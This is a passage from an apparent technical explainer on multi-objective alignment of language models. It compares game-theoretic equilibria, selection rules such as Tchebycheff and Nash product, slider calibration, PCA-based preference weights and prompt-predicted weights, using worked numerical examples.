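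*Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a different kind of game, in which each objective has a player who offers the language model an incentive for each possible next token. An offer can't exceed the objective's weight times its reward, and the player's gain shrinks by the amount offered. The method computes an equilibrium, where no player can benefit by changing only their own offers.

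Chen, Zhu and colleagues criticise methods that collapse several objectives into one score, because these may ignore conflicts. But they also prove that their equilibrium distribution π maximises

⟨π, Q⟩ − Jτ · KL(π ‖ π₀) − J · c(π).

Here Q is the weighted sum of rewards, ⟨π, Q⟩ is its average under π, J is the number of objectives, π₀ is the original model and τ controls how close π stays to it. The last term penalises making any option much less likely than it was under π₀.

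The user therefore still has to state weights. Suppose the game were played over five complete responses that were equally likely at the start. A response with a higher weighted sum would never get a lower probability than one with a lower sum, because if it did, swapping the two probabilities would raise the first term and leave both penalties unchanged. So D could never be the single most likely choice.

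The next table compares the rules that pick a single response. The settings for the threshold, Tchebycheff and distance rules show that D can win, but they are not evidence that it should.

| Rule | Setting in the example | Winner | What the user has to specify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected score | −15° | B | An exchange rate between attributes |
| Threshold, then maximise | Verbosity at most 60 | D | A limit, and what to do if no candidate meets it |
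| Tchebycheff | Ideal (70, 20), weights 8 and 1 | D | Weights and an ideal point |
| Distance to a target | Target (70, 50) | D | A target for every attribute, on comparable scales |
| Nash product | Fallback (50, 80) | B | A fallback point |

For length, the threshold is probably the easiest to state, because people often know the most they are willing to read.

### Where the direction comes from

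A user can set the direction with numbers or a slider, but equal steps on the slider don't give equal changes in the output. In the example, a slider from 0° to −45° in steps of 5° has ten settings. Three return A, one returns B and six return C.

Jiang and colleagues address this for trained models with two objectives. As the weight w changes from 0 to 1, the model's average scores move along the Pareto front. Their method estimates the distance s(w) covered so far and chooses weights at which s(w)/s(1) takes evenly spaced values. Equal steps of a slider built this way would move the output by equal distances, though these distances still depend on the units of the scores.

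Comparisons between responses can narrow down the direction without the user having to give any numbers. If a user prefers B to A, the direction must be steeper than −11.3°. If the same user also prefers B to C, it must be shallower than −19.3°, which leaves a range of 8°. Comparisons can also show that no single direction fits a user's preferences, as when the user prefers D to both A and B.

In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) learn weights from comparisons without using named attributes. For each of 550,000 pairs of better and worse responses, they subtract one response's internal representation from the other's. Principal component analysis then finds the main directions in which these differences vary. They use the first 100 components, each as a separate reward score.

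For a new user, component i gets the weight

kᵢ = exp(−Lᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(−Lⱼ),

where Lᵢ measures how badly that component predicts the user's choices. With three components and losses of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.2, the weights are 48%, 32% and 20%.

In a test on qualities such as humour and scientific rigour, five comparisons were enough to improve predictions of the preferred response substantially. With a 2B reward model, accuracy rose from 71.4% with a single score to 90.0%, and with an 8B model it rose from 84.4% to 93.1%. Fitting weights to 100 random components also raised accuracy, to up to 84.8% and 87.5% respectively, so much of the gain came from adapting to the user and the rest from the choice of components.

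Each "user" in this test represented a single quality, so the choices were probably more consistent than a real person's. Results were unstable with three comparisons, and on another benchmark they levelled off above about 15 comparisons. Luo and colleagues didn't check by hand what each component measures, so a user can't easily inspect or correct the learned preference.

In *Preference Orchestrator*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) predict the weights from the prompt. They argue that users often can't say how to balance, for example, honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness in advice on a sensitive political topic. To train the predictor, they take the preferred response to each prompt in an existing dataset and score it on every attribute. A softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one.

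This treats an attribute as important whenever it scores high, even if the score doesn't help choose among the answers. For example, every answer to a mathematics question may score high on harmlessness. The weights also depend on arbitrary offsets in the reward models' scores. If two reward models give scores of 2 and 1, a softmax with temperature 1 gives weights of 73% and 27%. Adding 2 to every score from the second model reverses the weights to 27% and 73%, although it changes no ranking on that attribute.

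The predicted weights still worked well in training. A 7B model trained with them won 63.5% of comparisons on the Arena-Hard benchmark, compared with 44.2% for one trained with equal weights for every prompt. A better fixed direction might have closed part of this gap. Liu and colleagues also offer a theorem, but as printed it gives only a lower limit on the adaptive method's error, so it can't support their conclusion that the error approaches zero with more training data.

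The predictor learns from responses that other people preferred, so it supplies a reasonable default rather than an individual's preference. Zhong and colleagues show that training one reward model on people with different weights amounts to using their average weights, which may match nobody. In the five-candidate example, the average of the directions for the users at 0° and −37° is (0.9, −0.3), which is at about −18°. B scores highest along that direction, although one user would choose A and the other C.
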